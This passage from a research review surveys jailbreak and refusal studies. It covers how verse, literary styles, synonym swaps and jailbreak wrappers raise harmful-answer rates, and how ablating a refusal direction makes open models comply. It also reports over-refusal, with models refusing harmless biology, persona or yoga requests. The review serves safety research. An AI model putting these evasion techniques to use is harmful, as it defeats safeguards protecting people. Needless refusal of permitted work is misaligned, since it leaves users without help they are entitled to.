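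These tiny differences grew during training. In a short test, runs from the same seed had diverged after the first training step. By the end of full pretraining, the reruns' parameters were almost as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed (about 94% of the distance).

After safety training, models from the original and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average, with an interval of 0.835 to 0.853. This is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for copies of one run. The small advantage over different seeds may not be general, because on harmless prompts models from the same seed agreed slightly less than models from different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851.

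The researchers also trained two runs that each combined the initial parameters of one seed with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between runs that shared only the initial parameters, 0.822 between runs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between runs that shared neither. Copies of one run are therefore similar because they share the trained base model, not the seed. A developer who repeats pretraining with the same data, code and seed should still expect a partly different set of working jailbreaks.

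This sensitivity may not be specific to refusal. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' stated favourite animals by training the models on lists of random numbers while leaving selected numbers out of the training loss. In these preliminary experiments, the most effective numbers varied even between seeds of the same training recipe.

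### Changing the safety data

The comparisons so far all used the same safety data. Chang and colleagues also tested the three base models from their main recipe with different safety data. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the supervised fine-tuning data with the same number from other public datasets and left the preference optimization stage unchanged. The effect of the pretraining run was about as large as before. With the new safety data, copies of one run correlated at 0.966 and models from different runs at 0.788.

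Chang and colleagues also compared models from the same pretraining run that were trained on different safety data. The correlation between these models was only 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Chance events in pretraining therefore dominate only when safety training stays the same. Chang and colleagues had predicted a correlation above 0.811, so they limit their conclusion to cases where post-training stays the same. Meade and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat and its imitation, which shared a base model but differed greatly under attack.

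Nearly all of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, on which models from the same run with different safety data correlated at 0.390. On the human-written templates they correlated at 0.821, compared with 0.773 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The original safety data included training prompts from WildJailbreak, which the replacement data lacked. Safety data may therefore mostly affect responses to prompts that resemble it, while the base model has more influence on responses to other prompts. The mismatched-generalization hypothesis would suggest the same division, but this evidence comes from one change of dataset and an analysis that the researchers added after seeing the results.

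The new safety data also lowered the average non-refusal rate from 49% to 25%, according to the judge. The 25 recipes all used the original safety data, and their averages ranged only from 46% to 66%. Large gaps in baseline transfer rates therefore more likely come from differences in safety training than from differences in pretraining data. The drop concerns only harmful prompts, so, as with Gemma 4, it doesn't show whether the models became better at recognizing harm.

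### Checking the judge by hand

Two of the researchers labeled 400 responses from across the 150 models without seeing the labels from WildGuard, the judge. After weighting the sample to represent all the responses, they found that 29.7% were not refusals, compared with 54.9% under WildGuard's labels. WildGuard correctly labeled 97.7% of the true non-refusals, but only 52.8% of the responses it labeled as non-refusals were actually non-refusals.

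Chang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the judge's rates by its precision, which they estimated separately for the two sources of prompts. The average non-refusal rate fell from 0.528 to 0.278 (interval 0.230 to 0.324), because almost half of the responses the judge had counted as non-refusals were refusals.

An error that scales all of a model's rates by the same factor leaves correlations unchanged. It would be more worrying if copies of one run wrote nearly identical responses, because the judge would then make the same mistakes on them and the copies would look more alike than they are. To test this, the two researchers labeled another 1,200 responses, with four models each answering 100 prompts three times.

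With their labels, copies of one run correlated more closely than models from different runs by 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294). With the judge's labels on the same responses, the difference was 0.203. These correlations are not corrected for noise. The pretraining run therefore probably does have an effect, but its size is less certain than the small intervals elsewhere in the study imply. The check covers only two pretraining runs, and the data are consistent with the judge inflating the difference by as much as 0.157.

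The two researchers also disagreed on some labels. In 152 cases, one labeled a response a refusal and the other labeled it a harmless answer. The same person chose refusal in 145 of them. The difference was still positive with each person's labels, 0.144 for one and 0.124 for the other.

### What a test of one checkpoint can show

A jailbreak test usually covers a single checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from one training run, so its ranking of attacks can be misleading. When one jailbreak template led another by 10 to 20 points on one checkpoint, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on another checkpoint from the same run, and 25.3% of the time on a checkpoint from a different run on the same data. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between runs.

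Comparisons of training data have the same problem. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order to the averages of all six models per recipe. They estimate the standard error of a recipe's average as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B n_P}}$$

where $n_B$ is the number of pretraining runs and $n_P$ the number of post-training seeds for each run. The standard deviations were about 2.7 points for the run ($\sigma_B$) and 2.1 for the post-training seed ($\sigma_P$). A single model gives an error of about 3.4 points, as large as the typical difference between recipes. Four post-training seeds on one run reduce it only to 2.9 points, while three runs with one seed each reduce it to 2.0. Repeating only the cheap part of training therefore helps less than repeating the expensive part.

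A developer who retrains a model and tests it only on jailbreaks that broke the old one will tend to underestimate the new model's weaknesses, because it has some that the old one lacked. These differences between runs could also help with defence. Chang and colleagues considered a system that refuses whenever either of two models refuses. Using two models from different runs reduced the share of reliable jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as using two copies of one run, with about the same over-refusal.

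The researchers could identify a model's pretraining run from its pattern of non-refusal rates across prompts. They picked the right run out of 75 for every model they tried, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. When the safety data changed, 50 prompts identified the run only 14% of the time, so the method might not work on a model that another developer has fine-tuned differently.

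It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial models, which are much larger. The effect of the pretraining run was somewhat larger at 150 and 300 million parameters than at one billion, but that range is too small to predict what happens in a model hundreds of times larger. Repeating the experiment at that scale would be very expensive, since even one run of a seven-billion-parameter model has taken about 15,000 hours of processor time. All the models also share one architecture family and one general post-training method. Some jailbreaks do carry over from one generation of large models to the next. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

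The main outcome is non-refusal. The three correlations were similar when Chang and colleagues counted only answers that the judge labeled harmful, at 0.986, 0.836 and 0.803, but that label doesn't show whether a one-billion-parameter model gave any usable help. The use of public prompts also limits the result, because an attack fitted to one run by automated search might transfer to other runs much less often.

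## Changing the wording and the harm separately

Researchers can test what triggers a refusal by rewriting a harmful request in a new style, or by putting a harmless request in alarming words or an odd structure.

### Harmful requests in a new style

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies on two sets of poems. For the first set, they wrote 20 poems by hand in English or Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction. For the second, they used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful prose requests from AILuminate, a public AI safety benchmark, into verse. Every model answered each prompt once. Three of the 25 models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, also labelled all the answers by majority vote.

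The hand-written poems got harmful answers 62% of the time on average, with a range from 0% on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The converted poems got them 43.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the same requests in prose. The rise varied enormously by company:

| Company or model family | Prose | Verse | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62.2 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 56.9 |
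| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 55.9 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 48.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 46.2 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38.2 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.1 |

Success rose in all 12 of the benchmark's categories of harm, by 25 points for sexual content and up to 45 for privacy, so the poems did not depend on a weakness in one subject. The judges counted an answer as harmful if it gave practical help or just went along with the request. Some of the rise may therefore come from answers that playfully engaged with the poem but gave no practical help.

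Within several model families, the smaller models gave fewer harmful answers to poems. On Claude Haiku 4.5, verse drew harmful answers less often than prose (0.6% against 2.3%). Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to understand the request in a poem, or may refuse ambiguous prompts. The judges labelled both refusals and bland commentary on the poem as safe, so the success rates can't distinguish between the two.

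The 62% figure is hard to interpret because only the converted set has a prose comparison. Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the same research group, later tested Qwen3-14B on 20 poems and a prose version of each, covering the same four areas of risk as the hand-written poems. The model gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. This was a tiny test on one model, but it suggests that a poem's high success rate may depend a good deal on the request it contains.

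*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on requests rewritten in five other styles drawn from literature, theology and philosophy. Plain requests got harmful answers 3.8% of the time and rewritten ones about 55%, with rates for individual styles ranging from 36.8% to 64.7%. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate on the rewritten prompts, at 16.7%, while OpenAI's and Qwen's were around 42% and several other companies' were above 65%.

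Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals still depend too much on surface form, but their rewriting changed the task as well as the style. Each prompt asks the model to perform a scholarly exercise on a text, such as interpreting or translating it, that is meant to produce the harmful content. The model's training to complete tasks may then work against its safety training, a conflict Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. The 55% figure combines any such effect with the effect of the style itself.

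### Whether a new style hides the harm

A new style could raise a jailbreak's success rate in two ways. It might hide the harm from the model, or the model might recognize the harm and still not refuse because its safety training contained few harmful requests in that style, as the mismatched-generalization hypothesis predicts.

The poems probably don't hide the request completely, because a model has to work out what a poem asks for before it can give a useful harmful answer. It could still work that out without recognizing that the request is harmful. The differences between companies' models also suggest that concealment isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can presumably both read a poem, yet GPT-5 gave harmful answers to the converted poems 6.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 66.7% of the time. Most of that gap must come from something other than reading ability,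 probably safety training or the filters around the models.

The conversion to verse mixed the two mechanisms. Sorokoletova and colleagues used the same benchmark and converting model, and they instructed that model to mask the request as well as to write verse. Their poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average.

To find out which features of verse mattered, researchers took 30 pairs of a poem and a prose request. They removed one device at a time, such as rhyme, metre or alliteration, from the poem and added it to the prose. On average, about 16% of Qwen3-14B's responses changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Removing rhyme made the responses to 5 of the 30 poems safe, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers.

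Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the unsafe answers in those seven cases to synonyms that had replaced explicit harmful words to make the lines rhyme, not to the rhyme itself. They then deliberately put the explicit terms into the poems and took them out of the prose, which changed the outcomes. Exchanging fairly neutral terms did not. No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient, and they conclude that verse works through accumulated irregularities together with the loss of explicit words.

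Of those two ingredients, vocabulary has the stronger evidence. Some of the 16% may come from rewording of any kind, so a useful control would have been to reword the prompts at random while keeping every poetic device. Replacing the name of a weapon with a metaphor also removes an alarming word and makes the harm harder to recognize, and either change could explain the vocabulary result.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 96 harmful requests in plain prose and added to the end of each a single word naming a literary or playful style, leaving every alarming word in place. Qwen3.5-4B's refusals fell by 18.6 points compared with adding neutral words of the same length, and by 30 points on harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. Words that people might expect to reassure a model, such as ones about education, professional work or fiction, did not lower refusals.

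A style can therefore weaken refusal even when the request is openly harmful, at least in this model. It is less clear how dangerous the resulting answers are, because the experiment counted refusals and a whimsical answer may contain little useful information.

Two additions to the poetry tests would help decide between the explanations. Researchers could ask each model to state what a poem requests. If the model names the harm but answers anyway, the poem did not hide the harm. They could also convert harmless but alarming requests into verse. If models refused those less often too, verse would be lowering refusals in general, as the style words did.

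### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The reverse test keeps the request harmless but makes it sound dangerous. The best-known collection of such requests is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. They wrote prompts by hand that use frightening words in harmless senses, and added harmful prompts for contrast.

Most models answer more of XSTest's harmless prompts, which share wording with harmful ones, than they would if vocabulary decided refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that Tulu 2, an open chat model built on Llama 2 7B, refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts and 83% of the harmful ones. The 83% figure is doubtful, though, because a version whose training data had no recognizable refusals still scored 79.5% on the harmful prompts. The judge may have counted answers that merely discouraged the user as refusals.

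*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a 12.2% refusal rate on XSTest for a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole response gradually instead of writing it from left to right. Two defences raised this rate by 8 and 16 percentage points but left refusals of ordinary science, maths and programming questions below 1%, so testing only ordinary questions would have missed the increase.

Xue and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless wording to the harmless parts of harmful training requests, which they call refusal triggers. GPT-4o removed everything harmful from each request, leaving, for example, a question about how to legally retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet. It then reworded what remained in three steps, making it less similar to the original training request each time.

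The table shows how often an "uncensored" Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the results when harmless examples had four-fifths of the training weight.

| Harmless test request | Before | After training on refusals only | After training mostly on harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover of a training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
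| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Less specific | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Very general | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals can do well by refusing everything. The last column is more informative. Refusals there fell from 71% to 45% as the wording moved away from the training requests, so the model had learned something specific to that wording. But 45% is still far above the original 2%, so much of the refusing evidently did not depend on close resemblance to the training requests.

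Another of their results suggests a broader cue. When the harmless training examples were ordinary instructions from the general-purpose dataset Alpaca, the fine-tuned Llama refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, which have almost no wording in common with harmful requests. It refused only 57.2% of a set of everyday user queries. Perhaps the model had learned to answer whatever resembled its harmless examples and to refuse the rest. When the harmless examples matched the harmful ones in wording, the refusal rate on maths problems fell to 1%.

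### How much one word matters

Fine-tuning experiments show that a model can learn to refuse in response to harmless wording, but they don't show how strongly a released model reacts to particular words. Zhang and colleagues measured this in eight open models by adding words to prompts and by replacing words already in them.

The first test used 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused 39% of the time on average. It added one word to each prompt. The word had a harmful meaning but was unrelated to the request. Refusals rose by 32 percentage points when the word came at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. In a separate chat, the model could pick out the added word at the end of 267 of the prompts. Refusals of those prompts rose by 33 points, so the model was not simply failing to notice that the word was out of place.

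However, adding a word may also change how harmful a prompt seems. When the researchers put the most alarming words at the end of harmless prompts, 98.6% of the resulting refusals treated the added word as part of the request. A human reader who found the name of a crime at the end of a cooking question might also wonder what the person wanted. Some of the rise in refusals could therefore be a response to perceived harm as much as to vocabulary.

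Replacing a word with a synonym is the cleaner test because the request should keep its meaning. In harmless prompts, replacing alarming words lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word with no particular effect changed refusals by at most 2 points, so the drop came from replacing alarming words specifically. In harmful prompts, replacing an alarming word lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, while the harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 4 points.

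Models still refused most of the harmful prompts they had refused before the most alarming word was replaced, which suggests that vocabulary has a real but secondary influence. If refusals depended only on harm, the replacements would have had no effect. The size of the influence is uncertain, partly because other alarming words may have remained in the prompts. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, no synonym kept the meaning without its own association with harm, so the test left out some of the most explicit requests. Language models, not people, also checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning.

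Phrases can affect refusals more than individual words do. Some harmless prompts contained a phrase that hinted at bad intent or asked for a procedure, and deleting that phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points. The deletion also changes the request, so the result doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of apparent purpose.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked 71,583 words by how far adding each one to a harmless prompt moved Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. They then drew 40 words from across the ranking and added them to new prompts. The rank correlation between a word's position and its effect on refusals was 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

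The rankings differ between models, but 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight. A disguise that removes one of these shared words removes a trigger in every model. Removing a word that only the source model reacts to does not help against the target model.

### A two-by-two test of harm and vocabulary

Replacing words with synonyms changes a request's vocabulary but not its harm. In July 2026, Kwon varied both harm and alarming vocabulary in one test, with 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. Kwon pre-registered the test, fixing the list of alarming words and the labels before looking at any results. The harmful prompts, with and without listed words, came from AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from XSTest and Alpaca.

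The table gives the refusal rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The odds of refusal are the share of prompts refused divided by the share not refused.

| Prompts | Source | Refused | Odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | Infinite |
| Harmful, no alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | Infinite |
| Harmless, alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 1.44 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | Alpaca | 8% | 0.087 |

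Kwon summarized the results with a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up the effects of different factors on the logarithm of the odds. If $p$ is the probability of refusal, $H$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is 1 for a prompt with alarming words and 0 otherwise, the fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 5.12\,H + 2.20\,V$$

where $\beta_0$ sets the odds for harmless prompts without alarming words. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds:

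$$e^{5.12} \approx 167 \qquad\qquad e^{2.20} \approx 9.0$$

By this estimate, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by about 167 and alarming words multiply them by about 9.

The 167 shouldn't be taken literally. The model refused every harmful prompt, so the odds in both harmful groups are infinite, and an ordinary logistic regression has no finite best value for the harm coefficient. A finite estimate implies that the fitting procedure limited the coefficient, most likely through a penalty on large values. The strength of that penalty would then largely determine the estimate. A penalty would also explain why the factor for vocabulary is only 9, when dividing the odds in the two harmless groups gives 1.44 / 0.087, or about 16.5.

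The 100% rates cause a second problem, a ceiling effect. Even if alarming words made the model more inclined to refuse harmful prompts, the refusal rate could not have risen above 100%. Equal rates in the two harmful groups therefore don't show that vocabulary has no effect on harmful prompts.

Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, a model that refuses only 63% of plain harmful prompts. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of the harmful prompts without them, and 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. Harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 (a coefficient of 2.83), and alarming vocabulary multiplied them by about 1.7 (a coefficient of 0.55).

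Harm is again well ahead, but the 7-point difference between the two harmful groups is uncertain. If each group again had 120 prompts, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{120} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{120}} \approx 0.062$$

A 95% interval then runs from about −5 to +19 points. Kwon calls the effect real but small. The data are also consistent with no effect, or with one as large as most of the effects Zhang and colleagues found when they replaced words in harmful prompts.

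All the harmless prompts with alarming words came from XSTest, and all those without came from Alpaca. The two datasets also differ in tone, subject and phrasing, so Kwon treats the gap between 59% and 8% as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words, and bases the conclusion that harm matters most on the two AdvBench groups, which share a source.

That comparison shows that a harmful prompt can trigger a refusal without containing words from the list, which is strong evidence against the theory that refusals respond to vocabulary alone. It can't show that harm triggers the refusal, because the prompts in both groups are harmful. Estimating the effect of harm requires comparing AdvBench with XSTest or Alpaca, which reintroduces the differences between the datasets. The two AdvBench groups also contain different requests, not the same requests reworded, so they may differ in severity.

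In a better version, all four kinds of prompt would cover the same subjects in the same style. This still wouldn't test the effect of structure, because the design varies only vocabulary. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak could produce the same four refusal rates.

### Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

Testing whether refusals respond to a prompt's structure requires harmless requests wrapped in the kind of text that jailbreaks put around harmful ones. The WildJailbreak dataset contains 78,706 wrapped harmless prompts and 82,728 wrapped harmful ones, plus 50,050 unwrapped prompts of each kind. A language model generated the wrapped prompts using tactics from real chat logs.

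*WildTeaming at Scale* fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general instructions plus various parts of this dataset. The results show how easily a model can learn to refuse a structure:

| Safety data | Wrapped harmless prompts refused | Wrapped harmful prompts, attack success | Plain harmful prompts, attack success | XSTest harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 71.0% | 59.1% | 8.4% |
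| Plain harmful only | 2.0% | 58.2% | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Wrapped harmful only | 54.8% | 1.0% | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both harmful kinds | 54.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| All four kinds | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 8.8% |

The model that trained only on wrapped harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless requests in wrappers, but it gave harmful answers to about a third of the plain harmful ones. This is close to what we would expect if the model responded only to structure. Training on plain harmful prompts did not make the model similarly sensitive to alarming words, since refusals on XSTest rose by only 2 points. One possible reason is that the general instructions included many innocent uses of alarming words but hardly any innocent wrappers, so the model had little chance to learn that a wrapper can be harmless.

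The low rates in the last row probably make the method look better than it is, because the wrapped test prompts came from the same process as the training data. The harmless wrapped prompts also test more than structure, because the plain prompts they were built from already contained alarming words or touched on sensitive subjects. A model could therefore refuse them because of their structure or their content.

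More recent models vary widely on these prompts. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) tested three commercial model families with different sets of instructions about how to reason:

| Model | Wrapped harmless prompts refused | Wrapped harmful prompts, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3–4% | 16–31% |
| Gemini | 9–28% | 9–18% |
| Claude | 29–34% | 5–10% |

Claude resisted harmful wrapped prompts best, but it also refused more harmless ones than any other model. Some of its resistance may therefore be caution about any wrapped prompt. It still distinguished considerably between harmful and harmless prompts, since it answered about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

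A low refusal rate on the harmless prompts doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that seldom refuses will do well on any test of over-refusal. *MedRiskEval* (2025) found that a group of small medical models did almost perfectly on the harmless prompts, but most of them refused only about 20% of the harmful wrapped prompts.

Before any extra safety training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Gupta and colleagues later fine-tuned on jailbreak prompts refused 17.5% of its responses to WildJailbreak's harmless wrapped prompts. The researchers collected four responses per prompt, and the model refused all four times on about 9% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, this would happen on fewer than one in a thousand:

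$$0.175^4 \approx 0.0009$$

The refusals therefore cluster on particular prompts, and those 9% of prompts account for about half of the refusals. Every prompt in the set has a wrapper, so having one can't be the whole cause. Something more specific must matter, perhaps the subject, a word or the kind of wrapper.

In principle, a model could learn to ignore wrappers and treat each request as if someone had asked it plainly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to give wrapped harmful requests the same response as the plain versions. Attack success fell to 5.7%, but the model answered only 75.5% of a mixture of XSTest and harmless WildJailbreak prompts. With a second method, which matched the model's internal activations across the two versions instead of its responses, attack success was 38.1% and the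 model answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts.

The first method worsened results on harmless requests, which should not have happened if the model had simply learned to look past the wrapper. Every training example was a harmful request that the model refused when asked plainly, so the correct response to a wrapped request was always a refusal. The model could therefore satisfy this training by treating the wrapper as a warning sign. The harmless test had only 191 prompts, and the intervals for the two methods overlap (66.5–83.8% and 81.8–94.2%). Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the problem.

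The same ambiguity affects tests with encoded requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful requests in encoded form. As with Gemma 4, the model may recognize the harm or may refuse any encoded request. Testing harmless requests in the same encoding can settle this, but only if their refusal rate is compared with the rate for the same requests in plain text. If a model refuses 99% of encoded harmless requests, the encoding has a large effect when the plain-text rate is 10% and almost none when it is 95%.

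Judging errors can also distort this comparison. In the same study, the judge of harmful answers flagged 61–70% of responses to plain harmless prompts; in effect, it was detecting that the model had not refused. The refusal judge wrongly counted responses as refusals when they only repeated the encoded text.

Persona prompts allow a neater comparison because researchers can change only the persona's identity and keep the prompt's structure the same. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to perform harmless classification tasks while adopting one of 15 social identities. These prompts put a role-play instruction before the request, similar to the one in persona jailbreaks, but jailbreak personas usually also tell the model to ignore its rules.

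The average refusal rate was 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised refusals by 12 to 17 points in several models and had no effect in others. Across models and tasks, refusals averaged 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. The instruction had the same form for both personas, so the difference must come from the words or the subject. But some of the refusals were statements that an AI has no personal opinions, which have little to do with harm.

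Newer models were much less prone to this. On the offensiveness task, refusals fell from 87.4% for Llama 2 13B to 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. But Gemma's refusals rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13.2% for the second-generation 9B model. Safety training therefore does not inevitably make a model sensitive to personas.

The effect of framing was more extreme for biology questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave commercial and open models the same research prompts in a baseline version and four alternative framings. One framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7% and Mistral Large 3's from 0.6% to 35.6%. The harm in the requests can't explain these increases unless that framing suggested a worse purpose.

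Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied far less, with a range of 5.6 points, but it had already refused 97.2% of the baseline prompts, so its rate could hardly rise. It also refused in 91.7% of its responses to harmless baseline prompts, compared with 41.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harmless set contained only 12 prompts, each asked five times, so these rates may not hold for other biology questions.

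## What the model represents when it refuses or complies

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model failed to detect the harm in a disguised request or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in an open model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### Finding a direction and steering along it

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Researchers can compute such a direction from any two sets of prompts. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets and $h(x)$ is the activation on prompt $x$ at one layer and token position, the direction is

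$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

The model may not use this difference for anything. To find out, researchers steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations as it runs, or they ablate the direction, which means removing it:

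$$h' = h + \alpha r \qquad\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In the example, ablation turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). If steering makes the model refuse harmless requests and ablation makes it answer harmful ones, the direction affects refusal. The direction could still represent harm, alarming vocabulary or refusal itself.

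In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. Ablating it largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

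One of their results suggests that refusal doesn't depend entirely on this direction. After they permanently removed it from the weights of Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in one benchmark when run without its default system prompt, but to 22.6% when run with it.

The prompts used to find a direction affect what it represents. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, contrasted prompts that a model had refused with prompts it had not. Both call the result a refusal direction, but the second direction also reflects any harmless requests that the model refused by mistake.

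### More than one refusal direction

Later studies found several refusal directions in the same model. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found multiple independent ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions in each of three models, one for each kind of request that a model should or does decline, including hate speech, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values in the Gemma model were 0.4 to 0.6.

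Steering along almost any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, mostly to between 90% and 100%. Rates that high leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues report that the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and wrongly refusing harmless ones was also similar at lower steering strengths. The main difference was in how the models refused. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, while others produced warnings about illegality.

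Ablation showed a clearer difference between the directions. Removing the general safety direction turned only 2–14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request turned 70–87% of them into answers. These results are consistent with the finding that one well-chosen direction controls most refusals, because the mixed direction is still a single direction. They suggest that such a direction combines several components, some shared by all refusals and others specific to a style or subject.

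Since so many directions can induce refusal, making a model refuse by steering is weak evidence about what its refusals normally respond to.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a signal of harm distinct from the signal to refuse. A chat model's software adds a few tokens after each user message to mark its end. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal often forms at these tokens, after the model has processed the request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

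Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks, into four groups according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of activations, and the harmless requests that it accepted formed another. The researchers then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests that the model accepted and which was closer to the harmless ones that it refused.

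| Mishandled requests | At the end of the request | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. But the later activations could also represent harm, if the model had misclassified the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

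To rule this out, they computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one, and tested both with an inverted question. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The correct answer is therefore a word of agreement for a harmful request and a word typical of refusals for a harmless one. The table, based on Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, shows the typical answers.

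| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Changing the harm signal reversed the model's judgement of the request, while adding the refusal direction produced "No" for both kinds of request, so the two directions do different things. The test is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the judgement of harm unchanged, because a push towards refusal words would produce "No" whatever the judgement was. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would have avoided this problem. The results also vary somewhat. One of the researchers wrote in the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model steered towards refusal sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer.

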